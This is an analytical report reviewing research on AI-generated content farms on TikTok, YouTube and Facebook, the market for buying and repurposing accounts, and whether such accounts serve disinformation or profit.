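The most detailed study comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) looked for TikTok accounts that mass-produce posts with AI and keep testing what catches on. To find them, the researchers opened a new TikTok account and trained its recommendation feed, first by watching a few dozen AI-made posts. Then, in three two-hour sessions in July and August 2025, they watched every post that looked AI-made to the end and skipped the rest within five seconds. They found 383 accounts and monitored 354 of them from 13 August to 13 September.

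The 354 accounts had 43,798 posts and more than 4.5 billion views, or about 100,000 views per post. The study's summary dates all the posts to the month of monitoring, but its results section puts only 9,898 of them there. The figure of 43,798 therefore seems to cover everything the accounts had posted up to then. The view count is still high, given that two thirds of the accounts had existed only since the start of 2025.

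The average is a poor guide to a typical account. Only 205 of the accounts added posts during the month, while 123 posted nothing and 26 ended with fewer posts than they started with. The account with the most views, "lucyvision0", got 98 million that month from AI videos of animals, sports and other subjects. Another, "vitosfrankai", posted 104 videos mocking authority figures, which averaged 774 views.

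One account posted 70 times in one day, but posting a lot did not reliably bring views. None of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed, and the correlation between new posts and views was only 0.20. Stanusch and colleagues explain that a few viral videos can draw more views than a large number of others. The correlation between new posts and new followers was much stronger, at 0.57. This is some of the best evidence that cheaply made content can attract followers, though gaining followers may also encourage people to keep posting.

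At the start of the month, 129 accounts had the 10,000 followers that TikTok requires for its payment programme. Only 89 of these also had enough recent views, and 62 of the 89 had posted at least one video longer than a minute, another condition. Only 13% of the posts qualified for payment. Most of the videos lasted five to eight seconds, about as long as a video generator produces in one go. The operators found it easier to gain followers than to get paid by TikTok, so they might well prefer to sell their accounts.

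Audiences gained this way can also be lost. By mid-November 2025, 68 of the 383 accounts were inaccessible, probably because TikTok had removed some and the owners had deleted others.

The sampling favoured successful accounts, because a recommendation feed mostly shows posts that the platform already promotes. The researchers would rarely have come across accounts that nobody watched, although they did find some very new ones. The feed also showed them more of whatever they had just watched, which may be why almost a third of the accounts posted sexualised images of women.

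### Labels and reach

TikTok requires people to label realistic AI-made content. Stanusch and colleagues found no label or disclosure on 55% of the posts they checked. Creators had applied TikTok's label to 30% and mentioned AI in the description of another 12%. TikTok itself had labelled 1.4%. Only about one creator in ten labelled everything.

The researchers found no relevant correlation between a TikTok post's reach and whether it had a label. This gives no sign that viewers avoid labelled posts or that TikTok shows them to fewer people, either of which would make it harder to gather followers. But the study was not an experiment, and creators may be more willing to label a talking cat than a fake news report. Many viewers presumably know that a talking cat is not real and watch anyway. If so, better labelling could reduce deception without making it much harder to gather followers with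 harmless content.

Among posts with comments, 16.5% had at least one early comment that mentioned AI or questioned whether the post was real. These comments were most common on political videos and fake news reports.

### Invented protests about 18 countries

The Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es investigated operators who used misleading content to attract followers. Its *TikTok polarization industry*, published in January 2026, identified 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-made videos of protests that never took place. Some showed Venezuelans weeping with joy in the streets or Iranians calling for freedom. The videos concerned 18 countries and together had more than 89 million views.

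The videos averaged about 15,000 views each, far below the average in the AI Forensics study. Just over 60 of the accounts, or about one in nine, had more than 10,000 followers. Some owners advertised their accounts for sale in their profiles, and others offered to sell them in private messages.

Accounts that gained followers could do so quickly. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026), a policy report on the same investigation, documents an account that gained 10,000 followers in nine days. Sellers claimed they could get 50,000 in three or four days with the right news story, but that is a sales pitch and should not count as data.

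Many of the 550 accounts had similar names, the same creation date or the same profile picture, so one person or group probably ran several of them. One operator who talked to Maldita ran at least three. The accounts therefore represent fewer than 550 independent attempts.

### Trial and error across subjects

An operator does not need to know in advance what people want to watch. Some accounts in Maldita's investigation had tried videos about babies or tarot before posting about protests, and some returned to such subjects when the protests were no longer in the news. One account's videos of protests in Venezuela got far more views than its earlier videos of babies. The operator Maldita interviewed chose countries by following the news.

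Accounts also tried politics as a subject, with little regard for which side they supported. During Chile's 2025 presidential election, one account posted videos in support of both candidates within hours of each other. "nocturnal_ai", an account in the AI Forensics study, mixed anti-immigrant videos with posts for and against candidates in Poland's 2025 elections. It got 8.4 million views from 109 videos before it became inaccessible.

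Maldita concludes that emotional political disinformation attracts followers much better than other content. That may be true while a country is in the news, but the published comparison comes from a single account. The accounts with the most views in the AI Forensics study mostly posted entertainment, such as animals, toddlers (including politicians depicted as toddlers), animated food and clickbait stories. If entertainment attracts people as well as false news does, an operator can build an audience without breaking any rule against misinformation.

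Other creators experiment in similar ways. Garilao, the student who earned $9,000 in his best month, told MPR News (2025) that his income jumped when he added characters from a popular AI meme to his cat videos. Tang and Wikström found accounts that posted dozens of videos a day of animals doing the same "motorbike dance", all made from one AI template. They point out that TikTok advises creators to post fresh and varied content often and on a small budget.

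AI helps with trial and error because each attempt takes less time. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a team that has made professional short videos for more than ten years. The team reports that a five-minute science video used to take it five days. It says it can now make three to five videos a day, at least 15 times as many, with a person checking each one.

If each video has a 1% chance of going viral, someone who makes ten videos has about a 10% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance. This calculation treats the videos as independent, so it may overstate the chance of success, because 100 versions of one idea may all fail for the same reason. The 1% would also fall if everyone made ten times as many videos for the same viewers. The demand view is most convincing here. AI could help the first people who use it build audiences cheaply, while later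 users need far more videos to get the same result.

Two thirds of the accounts in the AI Forensics study kept to one kind of content, and only 19% tried several. But new accounts kept appearing to exploit each new trend. Some operators may therefore experiment by opening an account for each idea and abandoning those that fail, which would also help explain why so many accounts were idle.

Maldita warns that an owner who posts only in support of one politician, purely for the views, ends up with an audience of that politician's supporters and can sell it to somebody who wants to influence them. The Chilean account that backed both candidates would be less useful to such a buyer. The warning is plausible, since the Vox politician in Spain bought an audience of this kind. However, Maldita did not measure the followers' politics or identify any political buyers.

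Followers may also lose interest when the subject changes. Two accounts in the AI Forensics study switched from other subjects to health advice and then began advertising supplements. Their engagement fell steeply, even though one kept using AI-made images. Two cases are weak evidence, and TikTok may have limited the reach of the advertisements.

### The earlier study of Facebook

Trial and error was already visible in the 125 Facebook pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied in 2024. A page would post a few dozen AI-generated images of snow carvings, then a few dozen of watermelon carvings, then plates of sushi. Houses and cabins were the most common theme, on 43 pages, followed by children on 28. One image of a kitchen, posted by a page that had once been about cooking, got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

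The pages averaged almost 147,000 followers, far above the median, because a few very large pages raised the average. Some pages older than AI image generators had switched from posting links to posting AI images and had begun posting more often. This suggests that their owners thought the images worked better, though the study did not measure how many followers the switch brought.

Follower counts need the most caution, because some pages grew before they had posted anything to attract people. The touring band's hacked page is therefore doubtful evidence that AI images attract followers. Its second post under the new name had 32,000 likes and 17,000 comments. Real people may have written many of those comments, but a page's operators can buy fake comments as well as fake followers.

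DiResta and Goldstein found the pages through repeated captions, complaints from Facebook users and recommendations in their own feeds. These methods, and the minimum of 50 AI-generated images, would leave out pages that failed early, used AI sparingly, or posted AI images too convincing for the researchers to detect.

### What 10,000 followers cost

Failed accounts add to the cost of each successful one. If an operator makes *n* videos per account at a cost of *c* each, and a share *q* of accounts pass 10,000 followers, each successful account costs *nc*/*q* on average.

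Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 10,289 of the videos in their study would have cost between $8,100 and $25,800 to generate, or $0.79 to $2.51 each. The accounts that Maldita found had posted an average of 10.5 protest videos. Combining the two gives a rough cost per successful account:

| Share of accounts that pass 10,000 followers | At $0.79 a video | At $2.51 a video |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, as in Maldita's sample | $76 | $243 |
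| 5% | $166 | $529 |
| 1% | $830 | $2,640 |

At 11%, a follower costs about 0.8 to 2.4 cents, or less if the account grows well past 10,000 followers. At 1%, growing an account would cost more than the most expensive TikTok account in the WhatsApp group that Mantzarlis followed. The true share is unknown but could be well below 11%, because accounts that nobody watched are hard for investigators to find.

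The figures leave out the operator's time and any videos on other subjects. They may also overstate the cash cost, since companies were offering some video generation for free to attract users. One free tool that the protest accounts used, OpenAI's Sora, has since closed, but many others remain. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026, though they will not post all of them.

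A very successful account can cost much less per follower. "realscarytok", which imitated television news reports, gained more than half a million followers with 1,333 videos. At the same prices, the videos would have cost $1,000 to $3,300, or less than a cent per follower. The account could no longer be accessed by 17 October 2025, and Stanusch and colleagues assume that TikTok removed it.

None of these studies compared AI-made accounts with similar accounts that used copied or handmade content. The owner of the Turkish account "Oy ve Hilesi" gathered 40,000 followers with romantic quotes years before generative AI, and copying a cat video is free. The studies therefore establish that AI-made content can attract followers cheaply, but not that it is cheaper than copying. AI probably has its clearest advantage when an operator wants dramatic footage of today's news and none exists to copy,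 as with the invented protests.

### AI-made content's share of posts and views

Recent measurements of how common AI-made content has become differ largely because they count different things. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI detection, flagged over 18% of the 43 million social media posts it had scanned since mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. Each post counts equally in these figures, however many people saw it, and any detector makes mistakes.

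Kapwing, a video-editing company, opened a new TikTok account and found that 59% of the recommended videos were AI slop, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. This part of the study covered the first 500 videos, according to PCWPlus' *A TikTok nagyrészt AI szemetet lapátol az új felhasználók elé*. An earlier test on YouTube found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts, or 21%, were AI-made. The Decoder reports that none of the first 16 were AI-made and that the share then rose steadily. Each test used a single new account, so the results may not apply to people whose feeds reflect years of viewing.

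AI-made channels have also gained many followers on YouTube. Kapwing found 278 AI-only channels among the 15,000 most popular, with 221 million subscribers between them, according to The Guardian's report *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*. That is an average of almost 800,000 each. AI-only channels made up only 2% of that group. In August 2025, however, they made up nearly one in ten of the world's fastest-growing channels, according to a Guardian analysis cited by The Decoder. The difference suggests that AI-only channels are growing rapidly, but they tend to be new, and new channels can grow quickly from a small base.

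In music, a large supply of AI-made content has attracted a small audience. AI-made tracks account for about 44% of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer but less than 3% of streams, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Most of those streams are probably from bots. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap because they compare new uploads with streams of all music, old and new. More importantly, Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, according to We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026). TikTok and YouTube, however, recommend AI-made videos to people who don't follow the accounts that post them. The audience for AI-made content seems to depend heavily on whether platforms recommend it.

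Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes closer to measuring views. It covered posts from October 2025 in French, Spanish, Polish and Slovak. The researchers searched for keywords on health, migration, climate change, national politics and the war in Ukraine, and drew 500 posts per platform and country. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers judged whether each post was misleading.

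AI-made content appeared in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook and under 5% on X and Instagram, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. About a quarter of the sampled TikTok posts were misleading, so AI-made misinformation was about 6% of the TikTok sample (0.25 × 0.24). It would be a much smaller share of everything on TikTok, because the sample covered only disputed public subjects and half the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation.

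The same study found that on most platforms, including TikTok, accounts that repeatedly posted misleading content did not gain followers significantly faster than credible accounts. The exception was X, where they grew about 3.5 times as fast. Few of these accounts may have relied on AI, but the result is another reason to doubt that political falsehoods are generally the best way to build an audience on TikTok.

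### Smaller languages

The European figures combine four countries, so they cannot show whether AI-made content does as well in Slovak as in French. In another AI Forensics study, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) compared the top 30 TikTok search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. AI-made content accounted for 21% to 27% of the results in each country, and Poland had about as much as Germany. Automated accounts had posted over 80% of the AI-made content.

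People in Poland therefore saw plenty of AI-made content, but some of it may have been in English, because the hashtags included #trump and #pope as well as Polish terms.

The 354 accounts in the later AI Forensics study had 25 different language settings, but 51% were set to English, 22% to Italian and less than 5% to any other language. This is limited evidence that AI works across languages. The researchers ran their search from Italy, which probably explains the Italian accounts. A search from Slovakia or Greece might have found more accounts in the local language. The setting dates from when the account was created, so it may not match the language of the posts.

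Language may matter little for some content. A video of a crowd waving flags needs only a short caption, and a video of a dancing cat needs none. The range of 18 countries in Maldita's research is good evidence that operators can move quickly between national subjects. It is weaker evidence that they can move between languages, because Spain, Chile and Venezuela all use Spanish.

AI-made content in small languages may be limited more by low earnings than by AI's abilities. TikTok's payment programme covers only eight countries, and advertisers pay more to reach American viewers, which favours content in English. People who build accounts for profit therefore have little reason to attract Slovak followers. A propagandist who wants a Slovak audience may find few such accounts for sale and have to build one.

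## What happens to accounts and their followers after a sale

Growing an account for resale makes sense only if its followers are still worth something to the buyer. The best evidence comes from Cuevas and colleagues, who tracked YouTube channels while they were for sale and after they took on a new identity. The final version of the study appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in August 2026. A 2025 draft gives more detail on some points, but several figures changed in the final version.

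### Channels for sale on Fameswap

From late October 2024 to March 2025, the researchers collected Fameswap's listings every day and checked each advertised YouTube channel about every three days. The listings included the channels' permanent IDs, so the researchers could recognise a channel after it changed its name. They found 4,641 channels with 823 million subscribers in total, counting a person once for each channel they subscribe to.

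Asking prices are a poor guide to what channels sell for. The sellers wanted $160.4 million altogether. That averages almost $35,000 per channel because a few of them asked for more than $1 million. The draft gives a much lower average of $5,400 for a channel with 105,751 subscribers, or about five cents per subscriber. This average presumably leaves out the most extreme listings.

Recorded sales were cheaper. Fameswap's seller profiles showed 2,930 transactions through its escrow service, and the 1,590 that disclosed a price averaged $731. Some probably involved accounts on other platforms, which Fameswap also lists. The researchers suspect that the public record overrepresents small, cheap accounts. Fameswap charges at least $50 for escrow, about 7% of the average disclosed price, so some buyers and sellers may prefer to deal privately.

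In the final version, 1,024 of the listed channels, about 22%, were repurposed. Together they had 193 million subscribers. Half of the repurposed channels had changed their handle, title and description within about 30 days of being listed.

Cuevas and colleagues treat a change of identity as a sign that a channel was sold. This is reasonable for a channel that was for sale, but an owner who finds no buyer can also rename the channel and try something else. Silverman faced the same uncertainty with the channels that switched to covering the Combs trial. The count of 1,024 also excludes any channel whose buyer kept the old name.

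A channel listed in March 2025 had only a few weeks to change before the researchers stopped watching. The share of channels eventually repurposed is therefore probably above 22%, and the typical delay is probably longer than 30 days.

### How many followers stay

Cuevas and colleagues tracked each channel's subscriber count from four weeks before it changed its handle to 12 weeks after. The channels had been growing slowly, and on average they grew faster after the change. The researchers infer that most subscribers stayed and did not notice what had happened.

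The final version adds a control group, which helps to rule out the possibility that YouTube channels in general were growing at the time. But a control group cannot show how many of the original subscribers left. If a channel starts with *S* subscribers, a share *d* of them leave and *g* new ones arrive, the new total is:

*S*(1 − *d*) + *g*

The researchers could see only each channel's total subscriber count. If a channel with 50,000 subscribers loses 15,000 and gains 17,500, its count rises by 5%, even though the buyer has lost 30% of the original audience. The average across channels can also rise because a few grow a lot while many others shrink.

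Some of the new subscribers may be fake. Cuevas and colleagues cite research that found fake subscribers for sale at $16.52 per 1,000, so replacing the 15,000 who left would cost about $250. A buyer who hopes to resell the channel or make it look popular has a reason to buy them.

Fake engagement tends to disappear, however. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest of NATO StratCom COE's annual tests, in which the centre buys fake engagement for posts it has created. On YouTube, only 56% of the fake engagement remained after four weeks. A single purchase of fake subscribers should therefore produce a jump followed by a decline. The growth that Cuevas and colleagues describe was consistent over 12 weeks, which points to real subscribers or repeated purchases.

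A subscriber who stays may still ignore the new videos. In an appendix to the draft, Cuevas and colleagues reproduce the record of an Uzbek-language news channel that became "Crypto Mike" in December 2024. The channel had 393,000 subscribers both just before and just after the change. The three old videos in the record had about 22,000, 105,000 and 207,000 views. A new video about cryptocurrency trading, posted two weeks after the change, had 824 views and three likes.

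Even if all those viewers were subscribers, they would make up only 0.2% of the channel's total, far below the 5% assumed in the earlier calculation of the cost per view of a bought audience. The new video may have been very recent when the researchers recorded its views, and one channel is too few to generalize from. But the case shows that a channel's subscriber count can stay stable after its audience has stopped watching. The channel has since been deleted.

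A case described by Elmas and colleagues went better for the new operators. A Saudi Twitter account had attracted followers by posting Islamic quotes and promising to follow people back. It had 90,000 followers when it became "@QtrGov" and spread a rumour of an attempted coup in Qatar, with a fake video of gunshots. The rumour drew 2,300 interactions, or about 2.6% of the follower count, though some probably came from people who did not follow the account, since other accounts promoted the rumour. A religious audience in the Gulf was much more likely to care about Qatar than Uzbek news viewers were to care about cryptocurrency in English.

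The longest record of retention comes from the Turkish account "Oy ve Hilesi", which still had 85% of its original follower count seven years after its sale. This figure too is a total, so it could include people who followed the account after the sale. To measure retention properly, researchers would need lists of followers from before and after a sale, or platform figures on how many people left.

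### How long the accounts last

Cuevas and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the Fameswap channels were still online after 200 days (95% confidence interval: 79% to 87.5%). They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which can handle channels that researchers started watching at different times. Whenever *d* of the *n* channels still under observation disappear, the method multiplies the running survival rate by (1 − *d*/*n*).

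Repurposed channels did not disappear significantly more often than those that had not been repurposed. Changing identity therefore did not seem to put a channel at much greater risk, although YouTube may have been suspicious of both groups because they were for sale.

About 91% of Fameswap channels lasted 90 days, compared with 96.7% of a much larger sample of YouTube channels in general. The draft describes the Fameswap channels' survival as "slightly lower", but they disappeared almost three times as often (9% against 3.3%). YouTube may have removed many of them, although owners can also delete channels themselves.

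These losses do not look unusually low compared with those on Twitter. By May 2022, about two years after the study's data ended, Twitter had suspended 20.7% of the accounts that Elmas and colleagues flagged as repurposed, and another 7.3% had been deleted. If Fameswap channels kept disappearing at the rate of the first 200 days, about 45% would be gone after two years.

Repurposed channels last much longer than ordinary fake accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues identified about 30,000 accounts that had delivered their fake engagement. Five weeks later, YouTube had removed 55% of those on its platform and X 82%, but TikTok had removed only 4%. The durability of repurposed channels probably helps explain why people pay hundreds of dollars for an established channel when a fake YouTube account costs about seven euro cents.

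### Prices and removals on other platforms

*Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* covers 38,253 listings that Mario Beluri and his colleagues collected from 11 marketplaces from February to June 2024. They also looked at hidden markets on the Tor network but found only 65 relevant posts on six of them, so most of the trade they could see was on ordinary websites.

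| Platform | Median asking price | Median followers advertised | Linked accounts no longer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 | 76,050 | 5.7% |
| X | $17 | 3,077 | 18.7% |
| Instagram | $298 | 26,998 | 46.4% |
| TikTok | $755 | 20,807 | 48.0% |
| YouTube | $759 | 25,700 | 5.0% |

Dividing the prices by the follower counts would be misleading. Only 40% of the listings gave a count, so the cheap Facebook accounts may not be the ones with large followings. Sellers may also have exaggerated their counts. The YouTube channels whose sellers provided a link had a median of 8,460 subscribers, a third of the advertised median, though sellers without links may have had larger channels and preferred not to identify them.

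Beluri and colleagues interpret the last column as a measure of the platforms' success in blocking accounts. But they acknowledge that an account on X can be "not found" because its owner changed the username, so a repurposed account with a new username would be counted as blocked. The same problem may affect the figures for TikTok and Instagram. It is less likely on YouTube, where a channel's ID never changes, which could explain part of the gap between YouTube's 5% and TikTok's 48%.

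A few sellers also claimed that their accounts earned money. The 164 who gave a monthly figure reported a median of $136. At that rate, a buyer who paid $759 would recover the price in about six months if the claim was true and the income continued. This fits the view that payments drive the trade, but fewer than one in 200 listings made such a claim.

To find scams, the researchers grouped about 205,000 posts by topic and read 25 posts from each of the 86 groups. They judged 16 groups to be scams, covering 18,792 posts by 3,769 accounts, or a third of the accounts they could inspect. Their broad definition included greetings and motivational phrases, on the grounds that such posts attract engagement that scammers can later exploit. The researchers also did not know which accounts had been sold, so some of the posts probably came from the sellers. The study is therefore weak evidence of what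 buyers do with accounts, though it is good evidence of what people post on accounts that are for sale.

Fake engagement is far cheaper than an established account. In a test with advertisements, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 fake comments, or about 0.7 cents each. Fake accounts cost from 0.8 cents on Instagram to 71.5 cents on VKontakte, a Russian social network. Fake likes and comments are enough for someone who only wants a post to look popular, so an established account is worth the extra money mainly to someone who wants real people to see the post or wants an account with a history.

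### What the repurposed channels posted

In the final version of the YouTube study, 53% of the 1,024 repurposed Fameswap channels, or about 543, carried policy-sensitive content. Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2026) report 374 channels with ideological content and 286 with financial content in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, a guide to replicating the study. These add up to 660, so if the two groups make up the whole 53%, about 117 channels belonged to both.

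The draft had a lower figure, 37%, for what it called "potentially problematic" content. Such a large change suggests that the result depends heavily on how the researchers classified content.

A language model, GPT-4o, assigned the topics from each channel's description and the titles and descriptions of its videos. The categories were broad. The researchers instructed the model to mark content about any national military as political, and one of their examples was a string of hashtags about the Indian army. Their example of news was a title about a woman who kept driving when the police ordered her to stop. The labels apply to whole channels, so they do not show how many of a channel's videos covered a topic.

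Nobody checked whether the videos were true, so the number of channels that spread ideological disinformation could be far smaller than the 374 with ideological content. It could be higher only if the model missed some. Many of the other channels had become quite ordinary, including some that belonged to companies or brands. Even these can mislead people slightly, since a customer may take 100,000 subscribers as a sign that a company is well known.

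The 53% figure should also be compared with ordinary YouTube channels, which discuss politics, religion and money too. For this, the researchers used a random sample of about 3,000 channels with more than 1,000 subscribers. The table below uses the draft's figures, which cover more topics than the published summary of the final version.

| Content | Repurposed Fameswap channels | Ordinary channels | Odds multiplier, Fameswap | Odds multiplier, wider sample |
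|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 11.1% | 1.4% | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Gambling | 5.3% | 1.7% | 3.9 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| AI-made | 10.5% | 2.2% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Religion | 20.3% | 15.4% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| News | 17.6% | 12.9% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Politics | 21.0% | 18.7% | 1.1 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |
| Health | 9.0% | 15.3% | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Repurposed channels were about eight times as likely as ordinary ones to cover cryptocurrency, but hardly more likely to cover politics.

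### How to read the odds multipliers

The multipliers come from a logistic regression, a method for estimating how several characteristics together are related to a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether a channel was repurposed. If *p* is the probability of that, the model is:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is either a characteristic of the channel, such as its average views, or a topic, which equals 1 if the channel covers it and 0 otherwise. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Changing a topic from 0 to 1 while everything else stays the same multiplies the odds by e^*β*.

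In the final version, the multipliers for AI-made content are about 3.2 (a *β* of about 1.16) for the Fameswap channels and 1.9 for repurposed channels found elsewhere on YouTube.

The raw percentages give a larger difference than the regression does. In the draft, 10.5% of repurposed Fameswap channels have AI-made content, compared with 2.2% of ordinary channels. The odds are therefore 0.117 (0.105/0.895) and 0.0225 (0.022/0.978), a ratio of 5.2. The regression lowers this ratio to 3.0 because repurposed channels differ from ordinary ones in other ways associated with AI use.

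One such difference is age. The oldest video on a repurposed Fameswap channel was 20 months old on average, compared with 11 years on an ordinary channel. A young channel is more likely to use AI simply because the tools are new. But a buyer may have deleted the old videos, which would make an old channel look young. Adjusting for age may therefore partly adjust for deletions made after a sale, and it is hard to tell whether this makes the multiplier for AI too high or too low.

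Repurposing can be rare among AI-made channels even if their odds of being repurposed are about three times those of ordinary channels. If an ordinary channel had a 0.25% chance of being repurposed in three months, odds 3.2 times as high would give an AI-made channel a chance of about 0.8%.

The draft's result for politics does not rule out a moderate association, because the 95% confidence interval for the Fameswap multiplier runs from about 0.8 to 1.6. Political content also overlaps heavily with news, and the model estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. A repurposed channel that carries political news may therefore raise the estimate for news but add little to the estimate for politics.

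### Whether the AI-made content came before or after the change

The language model mislabelled some channels' topics, so a human coder labelled a random 5% of the channels, 260 in all. The researchers used the model's errors on those channels to estimate its errors on the rest. For each checked channel, they subtracted the model's label from the coder's, multiplied the difference by 20 because each channel had a 1 in 20 chance of being checked, and added the result to the model's label.

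This correction is a sound way to handle random mistakes, but if the 260 checked channels were typical, only about 13 had the AI label. The coder also worked from titles and descriptions, so the correction could not account for AI-made videos whose owners did not mention AI.

Unequal disclosure could create the whole association. Suppose that one in five repurposed channels and one in five ordinary channels used AI, but that half of the repurposed channels using it said so, compared with a tenth of the ordinary ones. The researchers would then have found AI-made content on 10% of repurposed channels and 2% of ordinary ones, which is close to what they found. Such a difference in disclosure is plausible because people who run channels for profit may add hashtags such as "#AI" to attract viewers. Cuevas and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may have biased the result.

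The view that AI builds audiences that can later be used for disinformation depends on the AI-made content coming before the change of identity. If it came afterwards, buyers were using AI to fill channels that somebody else had grown, perhaps without AI.

The labels do not separate what a channel posted before it was repurposed from what it posted afterwards. The researchers meant them to describe the later posts, but the text they gave the language model could include old videos that the new owner had not deleted. The record of "Crypto Mike", for example, lists the old Uzbek news videos together with the new one about cryptocurrency. Cuevas and colleagues suggest that some of the religious and possibly pirated content they found was left over from the period when the channels were growing.

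So the association is compatible with channels using AI-made content to attract followers before a change, to fill the channel afterward, or both. The channel of entertaining facts is a clear case of AI-made content before a change, but the regression does not show that it was typical. For channels outside Fameswap, the researchers might be able to settle the question using the video titles and descriptions they collected from 1.4 million channels in January 2025, before those channels changed. They could search that material alone for mentions of AI.

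### How common repurposing is

The channels on Fameswap were for sale, so they cannot be used to estimate how often channels are repurposed on YouTube as a whole. Cuevas and colleagues therefore sampled 1.4 million channels from Social Blade, a statistics website that has indexed more than 68 million. They compared each channel's January 2025 profile with its March profile.

About 10,200 channels had changed their handle. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify which of these had been repurposed and checked a tenth of its decisions by hand. The model wrongly flagged 4.9% and missed 3.8%. They estimated that between 3,384 and 3,456 channels had been repurposed, or about 0.25% of the sample.

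They then applied the rate to the rest of Social Blade. At 0.24%, the lower end of their range, 68 million channels would include about 163,000 repurposed ones, or about 160,000 more than the 3,400 or so they had found. The draft gave this number as 16,000, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

Most of these channels are small. Only about 1,050 of the repurposed channels in the sample had more than 1,000 subscribers, and together they had 44 million. If the same proportion holds elsewhere, about 50,000 of the 160,000 channels would have more than 1,000 subscribers.

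The estimate may be too low, because 3.3% of the channels had disappeared by March and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had repurposed them first. It also depends on how well the sample represents Social Blade, which probably covers popular channels better than obscure ones. Neither problem is likely to change the general finding that repurposing affects a tiny share of channels in any three months, but well over 100,000 of them because YouTube is so large.

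The estimate also does not show how many of these channels were sold. In the wider sample, the researchers saw only that channels had changed identity, which an owner could have done to start a new project.

Elmas and colleagues had a harder task on Twitter, where they worked from an archive of 1% of all tweets, each with a snapshot of its author's profile. The archive covered 446 million accounts, 59 million of which had changed their screen name. The researchers trained their classifier partly on accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations, then on popular accounts with at least 5,000 followers.

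The first version of the classifier compared the old and new text of a profile. It counted the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and divided this by the length of the longer text. It flagged an account if both the name and the description had changed almost completely. This also flagged people who had rewritten their profiles for innocent reasons, so later versions checked for remaining links to the old identity, such as a former screen name in the new description.

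Two of the researchers checked 1,000 accounts that the first version had flagged. They judged 562 to be repurposed and 127 not to be, and they were unsure or disagreed about the other 311. A later, more accurate version flagged 106,548 of 1.57 million popular accounts, for a total of 180,689 changes of identity. Even if the researchers confirmed only 56% of these flagged accounts, as they did with the first version, about 60,000 would remain.

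The flagged Twitter accounts had changed identity 1.7 times on average, which suggests that many accounts do so more than once. Cuevas and colleagues found old copies of 819 channels listed on Fameswap in the Internet Archive, and 40% of those had used a different handle before they were put up for sale. Some of these earlier changes were probably minor. But after repeated sales and name changes, an account may have few followers left who remember what they originally chose to follow.

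### Telling followers about a change

Cuevas and colleagues propose notifying subscribers of changes to a channel, with more prominent notices for larger channels or more drastic changes. They do not want YouTube to search for bought channels instead, because they expect that this would only make the trade harder to observe.

In their data, only about a third of the channels that changed their handle had been repurposed. If subscribers got a notice for every new handle, most notices would report harmless changes, and subscribers might learn to ignore them. Limiting the notices to channels with more than 1,000 subscribers would leave out two thirds of the repurposed channels but still cover nearly all of the audience.

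In 2022, Facebook had a log of old names and sent notices to followers, but none of these studies tested whether these measures work. The renamed pages that DiResta and Goldstein found on Facebook suggest that the measures do not always stop a page from keeping or rebuilding a large following. But nobody knows how many followers those pages would have had without the notices.

The complaints in Paraguay are some evidence that followers object when they know an account has been repurposed, but that change was obvious without a notice. A platform could get much better evidence by randomly choosing some repurposed accounts, notifying their followers, and comparing how many unfollow those accounts with how many unfollow the rest.

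A notice to followers would not reach viewers who find the account through recommendations. In the earlier example with 20,000 recommended views per post, about 90% of the views would remain even if every follower left, unless the software then recommended the posts less. A list of the account's past names on its profile could inform viewers who come through recommendations, but only if they looked at it.

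Showing old names can also harm people who have good reasons for privacy. Elmas and colleagues warn that their own method could expose someone who once used a real name and later chose to be anonymous. A platform could avoid this by announcing that an account has changed its identity but withholding the old name, though subscribers might then struggle to remember what the account used to be.

Notices would probably hurt some buyers more than others. A propagandist who paid for a YouTube channel with 50,000 subscribers would lose much of the investment if most of them left. Someone who bought the same channel to earn advertising money could lose 90% of the subscribers and still have 5,000, more than the 1,000 that YouTube requires.

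## Whether repurposed accounts are used for disinformation or mainly for profit

The Fameswap data do not show who ran the repurposed channels or whether they deceived anyone. Individual cases from 2025 and 2026 give more detail. The main questions about each are how the operators obtained the accounts, whether AI-made content built the audience, what the accounts posted afterwards and who gained.

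### The 31 "Iran War Monitor" accounts

ThePrint's *Deluge of AI-generated Iran war videos from Pakistan* (2026) quotes 4 March posts by Nikita Bier, X's head of product, about 31 hacked accounts that one man in Pakistan had used for AI war videos. Their usernames had all changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or a variant. The first strikes on Iran came on 28 February, so either the operator anticipated the war or the one-day gap is due to time zones.

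The original owners had attracted whatever followers these accounts had, and the operator used AI for the content posted after the hack. Nothing in Bier's description suggests that AI built the audiences.

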